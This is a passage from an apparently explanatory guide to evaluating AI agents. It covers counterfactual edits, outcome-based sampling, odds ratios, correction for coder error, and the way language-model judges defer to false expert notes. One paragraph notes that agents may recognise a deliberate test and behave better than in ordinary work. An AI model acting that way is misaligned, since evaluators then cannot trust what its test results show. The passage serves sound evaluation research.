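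They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7 percent of these, at least one replacement improved the result. This probably overstates how often a single reply caused the bad result, because they tried about six replacements per conversation and compared each one with the original score, not with a fresh unedited run. They did repeat 60 of the largest effects twice more to check whether the effects were stable.

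In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) applied the method to successful trials as well as failed ones. They had a search agent answer 1,000 questions, then removed each document it had read, one at a time, and reran the agent from that point. One question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An early document named the governor, Linda Lingle, but did not mention her party. That document could not answer the question by itself, but without it the agent would not have known whom to look up next.

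Across 23,322 such removals, 35.7 percent of the documents helped the agent even though they did not help a model that saw only the document and the question. Someone reading the record could easily have dismissed them as irrelevant. The researchers did not average over repeated runs but turned off random word choice, which reduces variation without eliminating it. They claim the result only for the one small model they tested.

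### How an edit can mislead

Moving the blue door puts the robot in a kind of building it never trained in, so its behaviour there may not show how it works in ordinary buildings. The control edit, which moves a grey door instead, answers part of this objection. If the robot copes with that change, unfamiliar lobbies don't always make it fail. But the robot never trained with the blue door away from the shelf, and no change to an irrelevant feature can reproduce that particular unfamiliarity.

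Smaller edits help with the rest. The evaluator can move the door by one metre, then two, then five. A robot that follows the door should put the parcel down one, two and five metres from its usual place. A robot that seeks the shelf but changes its behaviour in strange surroundings should keep succeeding up to some distance and then fail abruptly. Zhou and colleagues moved objects by increasing amounts and found that OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding beyond 0.2 simulator units, and π0.5 beyond about 0.4. Either explanation would fit those success rates, but they also observed that the arms went to the original location even after small moves, which supports the shortcut explanation.

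An edit may instead make the task harder. If the evaluator moves the shelf behind a narrow gate, even a robot that seeks the shelf will fail. The evaluator can check for this by having another agent or a scripted solver complete the edited trial, as Canale and Soulis did for the tasks they generated. The evaluator can also swap two objects, so that each ends up in a place that was already within reach. *APT* (2026) describes the position changes in LIBERO-PRO as swaps of this kind, with the instruction unchanged. An arm that reaches for the usual place will then pick up one particular wrong object, which is much better evidence than a missed grasp. Difficulty is also a poor explanation for the 83 parcels at the blue door, because a harder task should make robots slow down or get lost, not consistently go to the same wrong place.

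Language-model agents may notice the edit. An agent that recognises a contradictory test as deliberate might behave better than it would in ordinary work, and the strict prompt in *ImpossibleBench* encouraged agents to look for such tests. An evaluator can search the agent's written reasoning for mentions of the edit, but an agent may notice it without mentioning it. It is safer to use edits that resemble ordinary variation, such as a layout found in some real buildings, and to make the control edit equally noticeable.

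Random variation is a problem even when the edit is perfect. Suppose an agent passes a task half the time, and the evaluator picks a trial that it passed. If the evaluator reruns that trial unedited, the agent will still fail half the time. An evaluator who reruns only the edited version could mistake such failures for an effect of the edit, so the evaluator needs to run both versions repeatedly.

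Finally, each result applies only to the feature the evaluator changed. The 83 parcels show that the robot follows something about the blue door, but this could be the colour, the frame or the light from its window. Painting a cupboard blue would test the colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek needed a similar extra test to discover that some agents that seemed to prefer yellow were relying on the green channel.

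An edit that has no effect is even harder to interpret, because the robot may have a fallback cue. Suppose it follows the blue door when it sees one and otherwise looks for a red doormat. Moving the doormat alone would change nothing, and the evaluator would wrongly rule out the doormat as a cue. Editing the cues together as well as separately would reveal the fallback. Combined edits can also hurt performance more than their separate effects suggest, as Fei and colleagues found when they tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes. But the number of combinations doubles with each additional cue, so an evaluator has to choose a few suspected cues beforehand and will miss any shortcut that nobody suspected.

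## A worked study design for estimating how common a mechanism is

An evaluator can have coders read a sample of trials to estimate how common a mechanism is, then edit some of those trials to check the coders' judgments. Suppose the delivery robot has failed 200 of 2,000 deliveries in ordinary service, and the evaluator suspects that it sometimes follows blue doors. Since the door usually stands beside the shelf, the coders look for trials in which the robot turns towards a blue door while the shelf is still out of view.

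Barke and colleagues needed 20 minutes per record. At that rate, reading all 2,000 records would take 667 hours. The coders instead read all 200 failures and a random 200 of the 1,800 successes, which takes 133 hours. They find the sign in 60 of the failures and 80 of the sampled successes.

### Weighting the successes

Each success that the coders read represents 9 successes, because they read 200 out of 1,800. Each failure represents only itself.

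| Deliveries | Sign | No sign | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Failures, all read | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Successes read | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| All successes, estimated | 720 | 1,080 | 1,800 |
| All deliveries, estimated | 780 | 1,220 | 2,000 |

The estimated base rate of the sign is 780 out of 2,000 deliveries, or 39 percent. Pooling the 400 records without weights would give 35 percent, because failures make up half of those records but only a tenth of the deliveries. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 33 to 45 percent. All of this uncertainty comes from sampling the successes, since the coders read every failure.

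The same table gives the risk of failure. The robot failed 60 of the 780 deliveries with the sign (7.7 percent) and 140 of the 1,220 without it (11.5 percent).

The 780 deliveries with the sign failed less often than the others. They had 60 failures, and would have had about 90 at the others' failure rate. Someone who had read only the failures would not know this, and would report that door-following "accounts for" 30 percent of them. That percentage is correct, but a developer would probably take it to mean that removing the habit would prevent up to 60 failures.

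Medical researchers often can't calculate such risks from a sample of patients and healthy people because, as *Excess Relative Risk as an Effect Measure in Case-Control Studies* explains, they generally don't know what fraction of the healthy population they sampled. An evaluator with a complete log of outcome labels knows the equivalent fraction.

### The odds ratio

Without the weights, the 400 records give badly wrong failure risks. Among the 140 records with the sign, 60 are failures, which is 43 percent, but only because the evaluator chose to include so many failures. The odds ratio avoids this problem:

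odds ratio = (60 × 120) / (140 × 80) = 0.64

Weighting the successes would multiply both the 120 and the 80 by 9, and the 9s would cancel. The odds of seeing the sign are therefore 0.64 times as high in failures as in successes, a ratio that can be measured directly from the sample. By the same arithmetic, the odds of failure are 0.64 times as high with the sign as without it, which is usually what the evaluator wants to know.

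Kerr, Greenland and colleagues (2023) set out this algebra in *Understanding and reporting odds ratios as rate-ratio estimates in case-control studies*. Its main condition is that selection must not depend on the feature under study. Suppose the evaluator picked short recordings to save time, and door-following deliveries tend to be short. The coders might then find the sign in 120 of the 200 successes instead of 80, and the odds ratio would drop to 0.29.

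Sampling by outcome is useful when the outcome is rare. The statistician Jerome Cornfield pointed out that a study which waits for people to develop a disease has to observe large numbers of them, usually for several years, while a retrospective study avoids observing so many healthy people. Similarly, a random sample of 400 robot deliveries would contain only about 40 failures. With the same underlying rates, the 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio would run from 0.32 to 1.31, compared with 0.42 to 0.97 in the actual design. However, a random sample of all trials would be better for an evaluator interested only in the base rate, because the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points instead of 6.

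The risk ratio is 7.7 percent divided by 11.5 percent, or 0.67. It is close to the odds ratio because the robot rarely fails, and the two would differ more for an agent that fails often. *Collapsibility in case-control studies* (Pearce, 2026) explains that the choice of comparison group also matters. If the coders compared the failures with a random sample of all deliveries, instead of only successes, the same formula would estimate the risk ratio.

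Neither ratio measures the effect of following the door. Suppose 1,000 of the deliveries were in easy buildings, where the robot never fails, and 1,000 were in hard buildings, where it fails one time in five whether or not it turns towards a door. Following the door would then have no effect on whether a delivery fails. But if the sign occurred in 480 easy deliveries and 300 hard ones, it would occur in 60 failures and 720 successes, the same counts the study estimated.

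It could even be harmful. If the sign occurs in 580 easy deliveries and 200 hard ones, the totals can still be the same. In that case, 60 of the 200 hard deliveries with the sign fail (30 percent), compared with 140 of the 800 hard deliveries without it (17.5 percent).

A 1959 paper on smoking and lung cancer by Cornfield and others gives a rule for how strong such a hidden factor has to be. To fully explain an association between an exposure and an outcome, the factor's risk ratios with the exposure and with the outcome must each be at least as large as the risk ratio between the two (Leppälä, 2023, *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*). Deliveries without the robot's sign are about 1.5 times as likely to fail. To fully explain this, hard buildings would have to be at least 1.5 times as common among those deliveries, and deliveries to hard buildings at least 1.5 times as likely to fail.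 Differences in difficulty could easily be that large.

The evaluator can reduce the problem by comparing deliveries within each level of difficulty, but should compare risks as well as odds ratios. In Pearce's example, an exposure doubles the risk of disease in both men and women, and equal numbers of each are exposed, so sex does not confound the comparison. Adjusting for sex still changes the odds ratio from 2.43 to 2.50, while the risk ratio stays at 2.00. A change in the odds ratio after adjusting for difficulty therefore does not prove that difficulty was distorting the result.

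### Coder errors

So far we have assumed that the coders always recognise the sign. Suppose instead that they flag 90 percent of the trials that have the sign (their sensitivity) and leave 95 percent of the trials without it unflagged (their specificity).

If a sign were rare, most of the trials these coders flagged would not have it. For example, if it occurred in 2 percent of 1,000 trials, they would flag 18 of the 20 trials that have it and 49 of the 980 that don't. Only 18 of the 67 flagged trials, or 27 percent, would have the sign.

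The Rogan–Gladen correction estimates the true share from the flagged share. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by adding the correct flags to the false ones:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the rare-sign example, this is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85, which gives the correct 2 percent. The correction recovers the overall rate but does not identify which 18 of the 67 flagged trials are true positives.

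For the delivery robot, the correction lowers the share of failures with the sign from 30 to 29.4 percent and raises the share of successes with it from 40 to 41.2 percent. The base rate rises only from 39 to 40 percent, because the coders' misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. The odds ratio falls from 0.64 to 0.60. Errors that are equally common in failures and successes usually make the two groups look more alike than they are.

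*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this correction in a study of scientific reviews. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly labelled 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs, for a sensitivity of 87.1 percent and a specificity of 96.8 percent. If it labelled 10 percent of a new set as similar, the corrected share would be about 8.1 percent. Because the accuracy figures are also estimates, the researchers resampled both them and the papers to calculate confidence intervals. The method assumes that the model was equally accurate across all 65,704 pairs.

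The correction can fail when those accuracy estimates are poor. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), specificity for one catalogue was estimated from only three labels, and three of that catalogue's four corrected rates were negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. The denominator is then close to zero.

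To measure the coders' accuracy, the evaluator needs trials with known answers, including some without the sign. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, created such a set by inserting single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. One language-model judge flagged 99 percent of the faulty runs, but it also flagged all 100 of the correct ones. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the rate at which a judge flags the original runs from the rate at which it flags their faulty copies. For this judge the difference was about zero. The robot's evaluator could test coders with pairs of simulated recordings that differ only in whether the robot turns towards the door early.

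Telling coders exactly what to look for can make them report it too often. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), an instruction to check for missing premises raised a language model's detection of them by 11 percentage points, but it also raised the false alarm rate on sound reasoning from 20 to 50 percent.

### When the coders find nothing

Suppose the coders had read only 60 successes and found no sign of the shortcut. If the shortcut's true share among successes were *p*, the probability of seeing none in 60 would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. That probability falls to 5 percent when *p* is 4.9 percent, so the evaluator can rule out higher shares with 95 percent confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit, 5 percent.

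If 4.9 percent of the 1,800 successes showed the sign, that would be about 88 trials, more than the 60 failures in which the coders found it. To lower the limit to 1 percent, the coders would have to read 299 successes without finding the sign in any of them.

The limit is higher if coders can miss the sign. With no false alarms, it rises from 4.9 to 5.4 percent at 90 percent sensitivity, and to 24 percent at 20 percent sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that reported no defects in a batch of transactions where human reviewers confirmed 23. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't recover those defects, because it starts from a flagged share of zero.

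The same calculation applies to false alarms. One of Mohammadi's judges flagged none of the 100 correct runs, but its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent (the upper end of a two-sided 95 percent interval). If 5 percent of runs in real use had faults, only 55 percent of the runs flagged at that rate would be faulty.

### Hiding the outcome from the coders

People judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician decided to operate on a man's heart, knowing that 8 percent of patients die from the operation. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across 140 pairs of ratings for cases that differed only in outcome,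 students rated the successful case higher in 44.3 percent of pairs and the failed one higher in 9.3 percent.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 online participants and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

The robot study is meant to measure whether the sign is related to failure. If coders use the outcome to decide whether they saw the sign, they create part of that relation themselves, even if their reasoning is sensible. Baron and Hershey point out that using the outcome can be reasonable when the decision-maker knew things the judge doesn't. A coder might likewise reason that a failed delivery probably involved some fault, and look harder for one.

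A modest bias would change the result. Suppose the coders' specificity for failures falls from 95 to 80 percent after they learn which deliveries failed. They would then flag about 81 failures instead of 60. The odds ratio would be 1.02, and the evaluator would conclude that the sign was unrelated to failure.

Language models are also open to suggestion when they act as coders. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four models tools to check agents' work, along with a false note attributed to an expert. They counted how often the note made a model abandon a verdict it had got right without it.

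| Tasks | False note that the agent failed | False note that the agent succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|
| Database (Postgres) | 61% | 34% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Command line (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 28% | 5% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 21% | 36% |

In another test, closer to failure coding, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read failed trials and marked which errors from a fixed list they contained. When it was given a note that an expert had found all the errors on the list, it marked about 80 percent of those it left unmarked without a note. When the note was only a request to check for those errors, it marked 22 to 24 percent.

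These experiments do not test an ordinary fail label, which names no particular error and is usually correct. Such a label may well have a smaller effect, but even a hedged remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the trial overturned about 11 percent of correct verdicts. Warning the model not to defer to earlier reviews helped only partly. For Sonnet, the warning cut the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18 to 5 percent, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30 to 12 percent.

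Hiding the outcome from the coders is safer. The evaluator should mix failures and successes in random order and remove the pass or fail labels and the grader's messages. The robot's coders need only the part of each recording before the shelf comes into view, so the evaluator can cut the rest. For other agents, the outcome may be obvious from the record itself. The evaluator can check by asking coders to guess the outcome after they code each trial.

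If coders must also judge the outcome, they should do so separately. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), annotators judged a model's final answer and checked its reasoning for errors as two independent questions, so they could mark an error in a trial with a correct answer or find no clear error in a trial with a wrong one.

### Checking the sign by moving the door

Even if the coding is accurate, the robot may have turned towards the blue door because the corridor bends that way. To test whether the sign reflects the mechanism, the evaluator randomly selects 40 of the 80 successes with the sign and 40 of the 120 without it. The evaluator then runs the robot again from the same starting states with the blue door moved and, as a control, with a grey door moved instead.

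Three of the possible results show how much the base rate depends on this step.

| Parcels taken to the moved blue door | Copies with the sign | Copies without the sign | Estimated share of successes governed by the door rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The sign works well | 34 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 43% |
| The sign misses most cases | 34 of 40 | 34 of 40 | 85% |
| The sign is mostly unrelated | 4 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 10% |

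The first estimate weights each group by its share of the successes: 0.40 × 34/40 + 0.60 × 6/40 = 0.43. With so few copies, its margin of error is about 9 percentage points. In the second row, the robot usually follows the door, but the coders can see it turn early in only some buildings. Correcting for coder error would not have revealed this, because the coders could have recorded every visible early turn correctly. Detecting it requires copies of trials without the sign, so the evaluator should not copy only the trials that look suspicious.

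The copies show only which rule governed the successes. If the first row is right, the door rule governed 43 percent of successes, which is about 39 percent of all deliveries. The evaluator doesn't know how many of the 200 failures it also governed, so failures could add between 0 and 10 percentage points. The base rate is therefore between 39 and 49 percent, before allowing for sampling error. This range also assumes that the robot follows the same rule in the original deliveries as in the copies.

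### What to report

The evaluator should start the study report with the sampling rule, including where the 2,000 trials came from, how the successes were chosen, and which trials were excluded. The base rate applies to that set of trials, and a test suite full of unusual buildings could give a very different rate. If the 2,000 trials are repeated runs of fewer tasks, the evaluator should report this and calculate uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, because runs of the same task tend to be alike.

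The report should give both raw shares (60 of 200 failures and 80 of 200 successes) and the weight of 9, so that a reader can recalculate the base rate and the odds ratio or apply a different correction for coder error. It should also give the coders' measured sensitivity and specificity, and the number of trials used to estimate them.

Agreement between coders needs a correction for chance. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), human annotators agreed about 70 percent of the time, but their average kappa was 0.42. The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be much larger for a rare sign. Two coders who each flagged 2 percent of trials at random would agree on about 96 percent of all trials, with an expected kappa of zero. The report should also state whether the coders knew the outcomes.

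Finally, the evaluator should state whether they are claiming that the mechanism exists, that it is common, or that it causes failures. If the robot repeatedly takes parcels to the moved blue door but still handles the moved grey one, the evaluator can claim that it sometimes follows blue doors. They can estimate how often it does so by using the weighted sample and the copies together. To claim that following the door causes ordinary failures, they would need a further experiment that prevents the robot from using the door as a cue and measures whether it fails less often in the same buildings.
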